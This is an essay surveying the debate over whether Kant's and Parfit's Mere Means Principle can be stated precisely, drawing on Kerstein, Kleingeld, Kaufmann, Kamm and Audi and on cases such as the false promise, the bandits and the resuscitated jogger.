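# Parfit's Mere Means Principle: can "it is wrong to treat anyone merely as a means" be stated precisely?

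## What is the Mere Means Principle, and what would a precise version have to do?

The Mere Means Principle is the claim that it is wrong to treat anyone merely as a means. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who in 1785 made it part of what he took to be the supreme principle of morality. The philosopher Derek Parfit named the principle and examined it in chapter 9 of *On What Matters* (2011), where he came to doubt that it explains why any act is wrong. People also appeal to it outside philosophy. Pauline Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (2020) mentions the struggle against slavery and the ethical codes for medical research on human subjects. Samuel Kerstein's *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds arguments about criminal punishment, terrorism, pornography and surrogate motherhood.

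People use each other all day, mostly without harm or offence. In Kerstein's example, customers use waiters to get a meal, and waiters use customers to get tips. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, describes a climber who stands on a companion's shoulders, using the companion as a ladder, and someone who uses a friend as a dictionary by asking how to spell a word. Nobody has a complaint in these cases, yet "You were just using me" is a complaint, and often a bitter one. The accusation depends entirely on the word "just" (Kant's "merely"), and philosophers have found it very hard to say what that word adds. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, still described the prohibition as difficult to spell out precisely, four years after offering her own definition.

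### Kant's formula and the false promise

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant starts from a distinction between things and persons. A thing has worth only relative to what somebody wants it for, whereas a person, meaning any rational being, exists as an end in itself. This limits what others may do to a person in pursuit of their own aims. From this he derives what philosophers call the Formula of Humanity, which commands us to use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". By "humanity" Kant means the capacity to set ends and to act on rational principles. This capacity cannot be separated from the person who has it, so he also speaks simply of using a person.

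Kant's formula requires more than the Mere Means Principle does. In one of his examples, a comfortable man acts wrongly by refusing to help anyone in distress. The man fails to treat others as ends, but he does not use anyone. Someone could therefore obey the Mere Means Principle and still act wrongly. Kant also thinks that people can use themselves merely as means, for instance by suicide, though most of the later debate concerns the treatment of others.

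For that, nearly everyone goes back to one example from Kant. A man needs money. He knows that he won't be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay it by a fixed date, so he makes the promise. His maxim (Kant's word for the general principle on which an agent acts) is to borrow whenever he believes himself short of money and to promise repayment, knowing that he will never repay. Kant first asks only what would happen if everyone acted on that maxim, and answers that nobody would believe such promises any more. A few pages later he returns to the example and considers what the promise does to the lender.

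Kant now writes that the borrower wants to use another human being merely as a means, "without the end also being contained in this other". An end is what someone acts for. The borrower's end is to get money and keep it. The lender believes he is making a loan and has agreed only to let the borrower have the money for a while, so he does not share that end.

Kant's next sentence begins with "For", so it gives a reason. In Allen Wood's translation, the lender "cannot possibly be in harmony with my way of conducting myself toward him", and so he cannot contain the end of the action. The version that Kerstein quotes has "agree to" instead of "be in harmony with", and Kleingeld's has "consent to". The choice of verb matters because much later theory about consent depends on it.

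Kant then says that the conflict is even clearer in attacks on people's freedom and property. His few lines on this limit how we can read the rest. Unlike the lender, who does not know what the borrower is doing, the victim of a robbery usually knows what is happening, as Parfit points out. If both cases involve the same fault, ignorance cannot be the only reason that the victims "cannot" agree to how they are treated.

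Most of the rival accounts come from two phrases in this passage. Some philosophers start from "contain the end" and ask whether the person used could share the user's aim. Others start from "cannot possibly" and ask whether that person could agree. Neither phrase is clear. The borrower may want the money for cancer research, an aim the lender might share, so Kerstein takes the relevant end to be the more immediate one of getting the money without repaying it. "Cannot" might mean that the lender has no chance to agree, or that agreeing would defeat his own plans. Some readers instead find a contradiction in his agreeing, since money he doesn't expect back is a gift, not a loan. It is also unclear whether he would be agreeing to the act, the maxim behind it, or this particular use of him.

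Unlike most readers, Kleingeld thinks Kant states the fault in the first sentence, where the lender's actual agreement is absent, and uses the second only to explain why it is absent. If she is right, the many accounts that start from what the lender *could* agree to have mistaken the explanation for the criterion. Melissa Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means* (2023), raises the more radical suspicion that the example itself has misled readers. She observes that it involves a duty that is sensitive to consent, since a lender who knew the facts could always choose to hand the money over anyway. Readers then came to expect consent to settle every case, but Fahmy thinks the prohibition also covers duties on which consent has no bearing.

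### Parfit's division of the formula

Parfit divides Kant's formula into two parts. According to Parfit, when Kant calls rational beings ends in themselves, he means in part that we must never treat them in ways to which they could not consent. Parfit turns this part into the Rational Consent Principle, under which we act wrongly if we treat someone in a way that they could not *rationally* agree to. The other part, "never merely as means", becomes the Mere Means Principle.

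Kant's remark that the lender cannot possibly agree comes in the middle of his explanation of what it is to use someone *merely as a means*. Parfit assigns the remark to the other half of the formula instead. He then takes the meaning of "merely" from ordinary speech, where we treat people merely as means if, roughly, we use them and also regard them as mere tools. Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, the two Kantian philosophers he is mainly arguing with, leave the remark where Kant put it. For them, a use is "mere" because the victim cannot consent to it. So when Parfit says that treating people merely as means does not make an act wrong, he and they are partly talking about different things.

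Parfit first set this out in his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley in November 2002, and expanded it in a book manuscript, *Climbing the Mountain* (2006), which went online that August. According to Suikkanen's *Introduction* (2009), further drafts circulated among philosophers, whose criticism shaped the book that appeared in 2011 as *On What Matters*. *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (IV)* (2012), one of a series of blog posts that follow the argument from draft to draft, finds that the published chapter changed very little from earlier versions.

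The lectures and the book use the name "Mere Means Principle" for different claims. In 2002 Parfit gave the name to a claim with two parts: it is wrong to *regard* anyone merely as a means, and it is wrong to *harm* anyone, without their consent, in a way that treats them merely as a means. In 2011 he used it for the simpler claim "It is wrong to treat anyone merely as a means", which *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013) quotes along with his two later revisions of it. Kerstein had already used the name for the simpler claim in *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009). If someone treats you merely as a means without harming you, the act is wrong according to the 2011 claim, but only the attitude is wrong according to the 2002 version. A counterexample to one version may therefore not apply to the other.

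### What precision would require

Kleingeld reports a widespread view that nobody can state the necessary and sufficient conditions for using a person merely as a means without getting some important group of cases wrong. A condition is necessary if nothing qualifies without it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough. Using the person at all is a necessary condition, which Kleingeld calls trivial but says people sometimes overlook. It is not sufficient, since diners normally use waiters without using them merely as a means. A complete definition gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, which philosophers mark with "if and only if".

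Many accounts supply less than that. One might say that anyone who deceives you into serving her ends treats you merely as a means, and that anyone who has your free and informed agreement does not. The first is a sufficient condition for treating someone merely as a means, and the second is a sufficient condition for not doing so. Both could be true and still leave some cases undecided. For example, a physician who tries an experimental technique on an unconscious patient has neither deceived the patient nor obtained any agreement, so neither condition settles whether she treats the patient merely as a means.

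A precise version would also have to specify how strong the prohibition is. Kant's is absolute, so no result, however good, could justify breaking it. In the usual example, a surgeon could save five patients by taking the organs of one unwilling person, and Kantians say that she must not. Kerstein imagines using one person, with no opportunity to refuse, to save a million from a nuclear conflagration. Some philosophers think that this would be permissible, but they can still call it *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it which other reasons outweigh.

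The weaker, pro tanto version cannot settle any case in which much good is at stake until someone specifies when the reason it gives is outweighed. It is also still open to some objections. A critic can refute an absolute prohibition with one act that falls under it but is permissible all things considered. Refuting the pro tanto version requires an act that falls under it and has nothing at all against it. Such acts are harder to find, but Parfit thinks he has some.

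### Four tests

Any formulation must condemn the clear cases, such as enslavement and dangerous medical experiments on people who do not know about them (Kleingeld), and mugging (Kerstein). A formulation presented as Kantian should also condemn borrowing money on a false promise to repay it, which is Kant's own example. A case can serve as a test only if Kantians and utilitarians already agree on the verdict, so killing one person to save five does not belong on the list, even though many Kantians would put it at the top. Chappell (2023), in *The Mere Means Objection*, replies for the utilitarians that someone who sacrifices one person to save five may still value that person as an end, and may be willing to give up interests of her own to spare him.

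A formulation must also permit innocent uses of people, as in the cases of the waiter, the human ladder, and the stranger whom Chappell's traveller asks for directions. Kerstein raises a difficult case in *Treating Others Merely as Means*. Suppose you are playing in a tennis tournament. You want to finish first, so you need opponents to beat. Your opponent cannot share that aim while he is pursuing the same title for himself. If it is wrong to use people whenever they cannot share your end, then you act wrongly, even though you have played by the rules and he entered freely.

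Kant's claim is about what we may do, so a precise version must apply to acts, and not only to the attitudes behind them. Someone who keeps a promise purely for his own benefit has a poor attitude to the person he promised, as Parfit remarks, but he does not act wrongly in keeping it. Kant himself distinguishes whether an act is right from whether it has moral worth, the credit an act earns from its motive. In 2002 Parfit concluded that the principle should apply only to attitudes. He may be right, but the best-known prohibition in Kant's ethics would then not rule out any acts.

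Finally, a formulation should explain why the acts it condemns are wrong. It can't do this if applying it requires already knowing which acts are wrong. For example, we could say that we treat a person merely as a means whenever we use them in a way that wrongs them. This definition condemns slavery and mugging, doesn't condemn waiters or tennis players, and concerns acts, but it is useless because we must already know which uses are wrong to apply it. Suikkanen reports a similar complaint from Parfit about the idea that we must treat people with respect: if respecting people just means not wronging them, respect cannot explain what wronging them is. Definitions in terms of rights, duties or dignity run some of the same risk, and Kerstein notes that they can be no clearer than the moral notions they borrow. Definitions without moral terms are easier to apply, so their mistakes are also easier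 to find.

One could object that this last demand goes beyond precision. A definition can be exact without explaining anything, and Kleingeld sets out only to say what using someone merely as a means *is*, leaving the question of why it is wrong for another occasion. Wood goes further, holding that people make far too much of the phrase and that no concrete duty follows from it. But Kant does seem to have wanted to derive duties from it. Kleingeld points out against Wood that Kant sorts his four examples in the *Groundwork* into two pairs, and that the suicide and the false promise differ from the neglected talents and the refusal of help in that somebody uses a person merely as a means.

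## When does one person use another at all?

A precise version of the principle needs a definition of using, because treating someone merely as a means involves using them. In everyday speech "she used me" is a complaint, but philosophers who write about the principle don't mean "using" as a criticism, and they usually equate using people with treating them as means. Parfit says that we treat people as a means whenever we make use of something about them, such as a skill or something they are doing. This specifies what about a person we can use, but it doesn't define using.

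Benefiting from someone is not enough to count as using them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein, following the political philosopher Robert Nozick, describes a runner on her usual route who enjoys hearing a passing stranger sing. She benefits from him but doesn't use him. In Kleingeld's example, I buy food for you while you are asleep because I know you want some. I have served one of your ends, but you cannot be using me, since you aren't doing anything. We also don't use everyone we respond to. A man who frowns at somebody coming towards him may only be showing that the other person is unwelcome.

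### Tools and obstacles

In 2009 Kerstein proposed that an agent uses another person if and only if he intentionally does something to that person in order to secure one of his ends, or as part of securing it. A passenger who boards a bus to get across town uses the driver. A wife who lies to her husband to keep his birthday party a surprise uses her husband, and someone who punches a mugger to break his grip uses the mugger. A pilot who bombs enemy combatants may foresee that bystanders will be hurt, but he does not use them unless he intentionally does something to them. He may still act wrongly even if he does not use them, as Kerstein adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*.

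This definition is too broad. Suppose a small child is about to fall through a balcony railing at a concert, and an usher pushes a spectator aside to reach the child. The usher intentionally does something to the spectator to achieve an end, so on the 2009 definition she uses the spectator. But the spectator is no help to her, since she would have reached the child sooner if the spectator had not been there.

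Paulus Kaufmann, in *Well-being and using persons*, makes the same point about tools. If I take a hammer out of the toolbox to look for a screwdriver, I am not using the hammer. His example with people is the Japanese chemical company Chisso, which released waste containing mercury into the sea near the city of Minamata and severely harmed about 10,000 people. Chisso's managers had no use for those people, and their plans would have gone more smoothly if nobody had lived there. What the managers did was terrible, but Kaufmann argues that they did not use anyone.

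T. M. Scanlon (2008) and Alexander Guerrero (2016) suggested repairing the definition by requiring that the agent also intend the other's presence or participation to contribute to the end. Kerstein adopted this in *How to Treat Persons* (2013), where an agent uses another person exactly when she intentionally does something to or with that person for the sake of an end and intends the person's presence or participation to help bring that end about. By this definition, the usher uses nobody, and neither does the person who punches the mugger, because the mugger's presence contributes nothing to the escape. That seems right, although Kerstein gives the mugger case to illustrate the older definition.

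One person can use almost anything about another. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises Kerstein's idea that an agent uses another "through using her capacities", and he counts emotional and physical capacities as well as rational ones. A tourist who asks the way uses a stranger's knowledge, and a politician who wants more money for the police uses the voters' fear of crime.

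Kaufmann, though, distinguishes presence from participation and thinks that only participation matters morally. He imagines a fugitive who comes to a river too deep to wade and too wide to jump. The fugitive shoots a man standing on the bank so that the man falls in, then walks across on his back. He needs only the man's body in the right place. Kaufmann remarks that shooting the man out of hatred would have been just as terrible, and that a victim who survived would hardly complain of having been used. He says we feel used when someone makes our own activity serve his purposes and ignores that we have purposes too.

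This is persuasive about the everyday complaint, but less persuasive as a limit on Kant's prohibition. Kleingeld points out that for Kant, anyone who uses a part of another person's body uses the person. She also notes that he condemned removing a tooth to transplant it into someone else's mouth, and a tooth doesn't participate in anything. But if using a body part counts as using the person, it is hard to say what else counts. Kerstein leaves open whether a biobank uses the people whose cells it stores, and whether a technology company uses the people whose social media activity it analyses.

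### Does a doctor use her patient?

On Kerstein's 2013 definition, a physician who treats a patient to save his life is using him, because she does something to him for the sake of an end and his presence is part of her plan. Kerstein accepts this implication, but Parfit, in *On What Matters*, found it implausible.

Kaufmann gives a reason to side with Parfit. In his view, we use a person only for goals that "point away" from that person, a phrase he borrows from Norvin Richards. We don't use a knife when we sharpen it, because the sharpness we want is a state of the knife. Similarly, Ron does not use Jill when he pretends to have forgotten something and slips back into a shop to buy the scarf she admired, because his goal is to please her. The condition also covers hostile goals. A driver who overtakes a slow cyclist and shouts insults at him isn't using the cyclist if he only wants to offend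 him and has no further purpose that the cyclist serves. If Kaufmann is right, the wife who plans the surprise party is not using her husband either.

Defenders of Kerstein's verdict point to a physician who uses a patient in a study of a new drug in order to improve the patient's condition. "Using" is the natural word, and the aim is the patient's own good. But the patient also serves the study, so the example shows only that someone can use a person and benefit him in the same act. Kerstein mentions a better case for another purpose, in which a doctor takes a vein from a patient's leg to repair her heart. The vein is clearly a means, and the patient may be the only one who gains. One could reply that the doctor uses the vein and not the patient, but anyone who agrees with Kant about body parts can't say this. So it seems too strict to say that we never use people for their own good, though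 it doesn't follow that every doctor who sets a bone is using someone.

If using people is not wrong in itself, it matters little what counts as using them. The question becomes important once a philosopher adds that using people without their consent is wrong. Unconscious patients cannot consent, so if a doctor who operates on them is using them, this view implies that the operation is wrong.

### "Use" or "treat"?

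Kleingeld traces some of the trouble to translation. Kant's verb in the Formula of Humanity is *brauchen* or *gebrauchen*, "to use". Two influential mid-twentieth-century translators, H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, wrote "treat" instead, probably because "using someone as an end" sounds odd in English. But Kant wrote exactly that, and repeated it in two later books. Kleingeld takes him to mean using people in a way that is consistent with their standing as ends. Mary Gregor's 1996 translation restored "use", but by then readers were accustomed to "treat". In a note to *Treating Others Merely as Means*, Kerstein says he put "treat" back into Gregor's sentence because it is more familiar.

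"Treat" is broader than "use". According to Kleingeld, it also covers regarding people as potentially useful, or as one regards things, without actually using them. In her account of Kant, Japa Pallikkathayil proposes that we treat a person merely as a means if and only if we violate her rights or express the denial of her equal standing. On this account, a criminal who violently shoves a bystander aside during his getaway treats her merely as a means, though he has no use for her. Kerstein objects that Kant's own examples, such as the false promise, involve using someone and not just treating them in some way.

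Some philosophers doubt that Kant's verb, "use", should decide the matter. Mieth and Rosenthal (2022), in *Blind Spots*, call it a linguistic lapse, since Kant wanted one verb for our relation to both means and ends, and "treating" suits that purpose better. Martin Sticker raises a related difficulty in *The Use of the Formula of Humanity*. If "use" limits the prohibition to the people we use, it should also limit the command to use people as ends, and then the formula gives us no positive duties to anyone else, such as the stranger in distress whom Kant's comfortable man ignores. Kleingeld replied in 2024 that only the final clause, "never merely as a means", is limited to using, and that "treating" may well be apt for the rest.

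A reader can also infer too strict a prohibition from the verb. Patrone (2018), in *Treating Others as Means, but not Merely as Means*, argues partly from Kant's use of *brauchen* that he does not allow us to use humanity as a means at all. In reply, Kleingeld cites a passage in which Kant says an employer may make direct use of a servant as a means to his own ends, while their contract lasts, without infringing on the servant's personality.

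Kleingeld seems right about the final clause, where Kant's examples fit his verb. But the correction weakens Parfit's position less than one might expect. His Mere Means Principle uses the word "treat", but he explains treating people as a means in terms of making use of them, and Kerstein also takes the two phrases to be equivalent. For both, the difficulty is saying what counts as using someone.

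### The user's own reasoning

Kleingeld's second point is about whose description of the act we should use. Imagine a woman at a music festival after dark who wants to rest without sitting in the mud. She sits on what she thinks is a large bag, but it is a man who has drunk himself into a coma. An onlooker might say that she is using him as a seat, although she believes she is using a bag.

Kleingeld holds that the woman does not use the man, because the woman's perspective decides the question. She points out that Kant's formula addresses the agent directly ("So act that you use ...") and that Kant describes the false promisor by what the promisor wills and has in mind. She concludes that an agent uses another person if and only if, in the reasoning behind the action, that person serves to realize or promote the agent's ends. Parfit's published chapter is fairly close to this view. According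 to *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (IV)*, he ties treating someone as a means to intentional action, and considers the agent's underlying maxims only in deciding whether someone is treated "merely" as a means. Under Kerstein's definition, the woman at the festival also does not use the man, since she doesn't intend to do anything to a man.

The same outward events may or may not involve using someone. Kleingeld considers a mine whose chemical runoff poisons a neighbour's well. If the owner chose the neighbour's property as a convenient place to dump chemicals, he used her. If he was merely negligent, he wronged her but did not use her.

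Kleingeld's definition has a weakness that Kerstein's lacks, because it does not require the user to do anything to or with the other person. Kaufmann describes a helicopter pilot who has to land in muddy country and chooses a spot close to where he has seen people walking. Kaufmann hesitates to say that the pilot uses the walkers, since the landing is unlikely to affect them. But they serve the pilot's end in his reasoning, so on Kleingeld's definition he seems to use them. The same goes for a runner who changes her route to hear the stranger sing. These cases matter because Kleingeld also says that we must make our use of people conditional on their consent, and neither the pilot nor the runner would think of asking for it.

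Theft raises the opposite worry. Fahmy objects that a thief may think only about the bag and give its owner no place in his reasoning. Kleingeld replies that my property, like my kidney, is so closely related to me that whoever takes it for his own purposes uses me. That may be right, but then deciding whether the thief uses the owner requires a view about what belongs to a person, as well as knowledge of the thief's thoughts.

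### The jogger in the park

A rescue case puts the most strain on these definitions. A jogger collapses in a park and stops breathing, and a passer-by gives her CPR. She is unconscious, so she cannot consent. If we use people merely as means whenever we use them without their actual consent, the passer-by seems to use her merely as a means by saving her life. Kerstein and other critics treat this as a reason to reject actual-consent accounts.

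The objection works only if the passer-by *uses* the jogger. He does on Kerstein's 2009 definition, because he intentionally presses on her chest to secure an end, her survival. He presumably does on the 2013 definition too, just as the physician uses her patient. He does not on Kaufmann's, because his goal is the jogger's own good. Kleingeld also holds that he does not, because his end is to save the jogger's life and his means is giving her CPR. The jogger herself is not a means, so the question whether he uses her *merely* as a means does not arise. Kleingeld likewise holds that a police officer who lawfully arrests escaped convicts does not use them, because the arrest is the officer's objective. An officer who frames an innocent man to prevent riots does use him.

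Kleingeld's narrower idea of use removes the worry about the jogger. Kleingeld calls the worry "an artefact of an unfortunate translation", but Kerstein's definitions are definitions of *using*, so someone who accepts them can translate Kant perfectly and still conclude that the passer-by uses the jogger.

Now change only the rescuer's reasons. Kleingeld imagines a would-be hero who roams the parks looking for people to resuscitate, because he wants to be famous. He does exactly what the passer-by did, and the jogger survives. But she now serves his end of becoming famous, so he uses her, and without her consent. (Kleingeld still thinks it permissible for him to resuscitate her, and finds the fault in his maxim.)

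Many real rescuers fall between these two. A paramedic may want to save the jogger both for her own sake and to earn a living. Kleingeld says that a mason may use a client as a means to obtain money, and the paramedic seems to use the jogger in the same sense. So the definition of use cannot exclude every rescue. The philosopher Irina Schumski objected more generally that the definition was the wrong tool for the problem, and that Kleingeld should address the lack of consent.

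In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld defended her original answer for the original case but added another. Rescuers may presume that people who suddenly collapse want to go on living, unless, for example, a living will shows otherwise. This presumption covers the CPR but not the would-be hero's project, and Kleingeld says he may not post pictures of the unconscious jogger with his hands on her chest. She does not discuss the paramedic's wages, though it seems safe to presume that the jogger would not mind them.

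## What does the word "merely" add on Parfit's account?

For Parfit, whether the would-be hero uses the jogger *merely* as a means depends on how he regards her. If he wants to be famous but would also have stopped to help her with nobody watching, he uses her, but not merely as a means. He probably does use her merely as a means if he would otherwise have stepped over her, even though he presses on her chest in the same way in both cases.

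### The Rough Definition

According to the Rough Definition in Parfit's *On What Matters*, we treat people merely as a means if we use them and also regard them as "a mere instrument or tool". Regarding people this way means disregarding their well-being and moral claims, and being ready to do to them whatever would best serve our purposes. Kerstein, who quotes the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a kidnapper who uses her victim for profit and would do anything to him that profit required. He points out that Parfit takes "merely" quite literally, in that the kidnapper sees her victim as a tool and nothing else.

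The attitude alone is not enough, because the agent must also use the person. Parfit's 2006 draft discusses a Bad Samaritan, who ignores an injured man and walks past him. According to *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (II)* (2011), Parfit denies that this traveller treats the man merely as a means and says that he treats him as a thing, which may be worse.

In 2002 Parfit explained the difference between using and merely using by comparing two scientists who experiment on animals. One chooses whatever methods give her the best data, however much pain they cause. The other uses only painless methods, though she knows they are less effective. Both use their animals, but only the first treats them merely as a means, because the second scientist's concern for the animals limits what she will do to them. Animals can't agree to take part in an experiment, so Parfit cannot be relying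 on consent to draw this distinction, as O'Neill and Korsgaard do.

For an example with people, Parfit uses his mother's encounter with bandits, who stopped her boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their moral principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Parfit accepts that the bandits may have acted wrongly, but he denies that they treated his mother merely as a means. He thinks it is enough that they refused to take both rings because they thought it wrong, even if that belief was false.

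This claim about robbers is surprising, because Kant uses attacks on property as an especially clear example of treating people merely as means. But on Parfit's account, "merely" describes how completely someone disregards another person, and a person can do serious wrong while disregarding the victim only in part. A robbery can therefore be wrong even if the robber did not treat his victim merely as a means.

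### What the agent would have done

An onlooker cannot always see this kind of disregard in what someone does. Suppose the scientist who cares only about data runs a few experiments that happen to be painless. Parfit says that she still treats those animals merely as a means, because she would inflict any amount of pain on them if it were even slightly more convenient. Suppose her colleague, in one experiment, uses the most effective method because this time it causes no pain. It would be very implausible to say that the colleague then treats her animals merely as a means. The two scientists might do the same thing to the same kind of animal, but they would differ in what each would have done if a painful method had worked better.

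For the same reason, we can treat people well and still treat them merely as a means. Parfit mentions someone who treats another person well only in order to discover her weaknesses or inherit her wealth.

Parfit's account needs these facts about what people would have done. If all that mattered was whether the agent actually holds back in some way, the careless scientist would stop treating her animals merely as a means whenever painless methods happened to be convenient, and start again when they weren't, though nothing about her had changed. Parfit argues in a similar way about a person who injures a stranger's finger to save his own life. If he would have accepted a great burden to spare the stranger a further injury, Parfit argues, it can't matter that he never had the chance.

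This seems right about the attitude, but it makes the definition harder to apply. We often don't know what other people would have done in circumstances that never came about, and we are not very reliable about ourselves. It is also unclear how far those circumstances may differ from the actual ones. The considerate scientist might agree to cause pain if nothing else would stop an epidemic. That presumably does not put her in the same class as her colleague, who would do it to save a few minutes. Most people who use others fall somewhere between those two, but the Rough Definition covers only people who ignore someone's well-being and moral claims altogether.

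### The slave-owner who lets his slaves rest

Frances Kamm objected that this makes the principle too weak. She imagined a slave-owner who lets his slaves rest during the hottest part of the day. If he does so out of slight concern for them, he does not ignore their well-being, so he does not regard them as *mere* tools. The Mere Means Principle therefore does not condemn him, at least on Parfit's reading of "merely". This is a serious failure, since slavery is about the clearest case of treating people merely as means.

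Parfit answered by extending the principle. His Second Mere Means Principle also condemns acts that come close to treating someone merely as a means. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we come close when we use people and give "too little weight" to their well-being or moral claims. The slave-owner gives his slaves' well-being some weight, but far too little. *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons As Ends (III)* (2012) reports that Parfit's 2008 draft compares this to a rich person who gives the poor extremely little, and so still fails in the duty to give. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* says that without the amendment, someone might comply with the principle by treating a person as an end of minimal significance.

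*Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (II)* finds the amendment unnecessary. A sensible owner does not work a tool until it breaks, so the slave-owner who lets his slaves rest at midday may only be looking after his equipment. To own people as slaves is to treat them as tools, whatever comforts they get.

That is a fair description of one slave-owner, but Kamm's objection needs a different one. Suppose a new supply of cheap slaves made it profitable to work the present ones through the heat. An owner who then cancelled their rest break would be the prudent tool-owner, whom the original principle already condemns. An owner who kept the break and accepted a small loss would have a real but very limited concern for his slaves. The Rough Definition does not cover this second owner, who could well exist. Insisting that owning slaves is enough by itself to make the use "mere" would mean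 giving up Parfit's definition, which is about how the owner regards his slaves and not about the institution.

The amendment makes the principle less precise. We can often tell whether someone ignores another person's well-being without first settling any large moral question, but to tell whether someone gives it *too little* weight, we must know how much it deserves. The bandits, for example, presumably gave too little weight to Parfit's mother's claim to her own rings. If any shortfall counts as coming close, then they came close, and so does nearly everyone who wrongs a person by using them. If only a large shortfall counts, we must specify how large.

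*Parfit's Mere Means Principles* proposes a replacement that avoids the question of how close is too close. Its Full Appreciation Principle says it is wrong to act in ways incompatible with fully appreciating a person's rational nature and status as an end. A slave-owner could not meet that standard by giving slaves rest breaks. But the post concedes that the principle's demands are less clear. We have a fair grasp of what it means, in ordinary language, to treat someone merely as a means, whereas Kantians and utilitarians can interpret "full appreciation" differently.

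### Two ways to stay clear of the principle

Parfit tried to limit the problem by specifying when the Second Mere Means Principle does not apply. We neither treat people merely as a means nor come close to doing so if some relevant moral belief or concern governs or guides our treatment of them "in sufficiently important ways", or if we bear, or would relevantly choose to bear, some great burden for their sake.

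The bandits and the considerate scientist seem to meet the condition about moral beliefs and concerns. The slave-owner is supposed to fail it. Parfit's 2006 draft also has a slave-owner who refrains from whipping his slaves for sadistic pleasure, and Parfit thinks this restraint does not excuse him. *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons As Ends (III)* points out that relevance and importance both come in degrees, so it is often unclear whether someone meets the condition. *Parfit, Derek* (2012), a set of page-by-page notes on the published chapter, complains that Parfit moves on without making clear what the two conditions mean.

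Governance seems to depend more on how much the restraint leaves the user free to do than on how much the user gives up. The scientist gives up better data, and the bandits gave up half of what they could have taken. But the slave-owner also gives something up when he allows a midday rest, perhaps several hours of work from each slave every day, and we would not change our minds about him if we learned that those hours were worth more than what the bandits left. He may still sell his slaves, separate their families and take everything they produce, whereas the bandits could take a ring. This explains the different verdicts, but only because we already judge that a person's claim to freedom is far more important than a claim to jewellery.

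Parfit does have a more definite answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein considers the proposal that moral concern governs a use sufficiently when the user tries to use people only in ways to which they can rationally consent, and succeeds. Parfit had already claimed in 2002 that anyone who would never go beyond this limit does not treat people merely as a means. The limit excludes slavery if we assume that slaves could not rationally consent to their treatment. But it doesn't settle the case of the bandits, because even if this restraint is enough, a weaker one, such as taking only half, might be enough too. The limit is also only as clear as the idea of what people could rationally consent to, which allows much more than most Kantians would accept.

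### A false promiser with scruples

Kerstein uses Kant's own example against the Rough Definition. A borrower makes a false promise to get money, but he would not murder the lender's family to get it. He also would not make the promise if losing the money were likely to bankrupt the lender, because he has some concern for the lender apart from what he can get out of him. By Kant's standards, this borrower still treats the lender merely as a means, since his scruples don't make the lender share his end. By the Rough Definition, he apparently does not, because he doesn't ignore the lender's well-being and would not treat him in whatever way best served his own aims.

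The borrower may violate the Second Mere Means Principle, since one can plausibly say that he gives the lender's claims some weight but too little. But he also seems to meet Parfit's condition about moral concern at least as well as the bandits, who left each victim half of his property. He takes only what the lender can afford to lose, and he would give up the scheme if the lender could not afford it. If a rule against taking more than half is "sufficiently important" to clear the bandits, it is hard to see why a rule against ruining people should not clear the borrower.

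Parfit could accept this and say that the false promise is wrong for some other reason. He says something similar about other cases, and his account does not commit him to Kant's verdict. But Kant chose the false promise to illustrate what using someone merely as a means *is*. If a definition implies that this borrower does not use the lender merely as a means, it might still capture what people mean when they complain "You were just using me", though even that is doubtful. The lender would surely feel used on discovering the truth, and would not feel much better on learning that the borrower had first checked the lender's bank balance.

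### Would a sacrifice excuse the use?

The condition about burdens starts from the sensible thought that nobody gives up something important for the sake of a screwdriver. *The Mere Means Objection* uses this to argue that someone who would make real sacrifices for a person cannot regard that person as a mere means, entirely without moral importance. Parfit adds that people who take on such burdens may be acting out of love or sympathy, with no moral belief in mind.

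But someone's readiness to make a sacrifice for a person on one occasion may be little evidence of how he treats her on others. A man might be willing to run into a burning house for his wife, yet treat her from day to day as an unpaid servant and never ask whether she wants to live like that. His willingness to save her from a fire that never happens does not seem to make his everyday treatment of her any better. *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (IV)* observes that a sacrifice we are prepared to make need not prevent us from treating someone merely as a means now.

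The word "relevantly" is meant to deal with this. According to *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (II)*, the burden must have enough moral relevance to the act in question. So we should ask what the husband would give up to spare his wife the drudgery, and he may be willing to give up nothing. This handles the case, but the condition about burdens then adds less. If the sacrifice has to concern the very use in question, a person who meets this condition will usually also have a concern that limits that use, and so will meet the other condition.

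What it means to *regard* someone as a tool is also disputed. If regarding is a lasting attitude, the husband doesn't regard his wife as a mere tool even at dinner, because he is never willing to let her burn. If it depends on how he thinks of her while he uses her, he may well regard her that way most evenings. Parfit's emphasis on "underlying policies and attitudes" suggests the lasting kind, but a policy of saving her in emergencies can leave open how he treats her at dinner. The complaint "You were just using me" is often about a single episode between people who otherwise care for each other.

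### Audi's account by motive

Robert Audi has developed a similar account that relies more heavily on motives. Walden's review of Audi's 2016 book, *Means, Ends, and Persons*, explains that Audi distinguishes treating someone *solely* as a means from treating someone *merely* as a means. A passenger may think of the bus driver only as a way of getting to work, but most passengers would want to help if the driver clutched his chest and gasped. They treat him solely as a means, and Audi does not object to that. A passenger who would feel no concern for him at all treats him merely as a means. In another review, Paul Formosa gives the example of someone who asks a stranger for directions, consulting her as one would a map, and then sees her start to choke.

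Audi's "merely" is stricter than the ordinary "only". On his definition, we treat a person merely as a means when we do something to them to achieve a further end, have no motivating concern for any other aspect of the action, and are disposed not to acquire one. This is close to Parfit's "merely", which also depends on what we would do if things went differently. Audi adds that people who act this way typically do so without certain kinds of constraint.

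The distinction is useful because someone can fail to treat a person as an end without treating them merely as a means. In Formosa's summary, a mother who feeds her baby hurriedly to get some quiet does not treat the baby as an end. For Audi, this failure need not be even prima facie wrong (wrong unless something else justifies it). Presumably she does not treat the baby merely as a means either, since she would immediately help if it choked.

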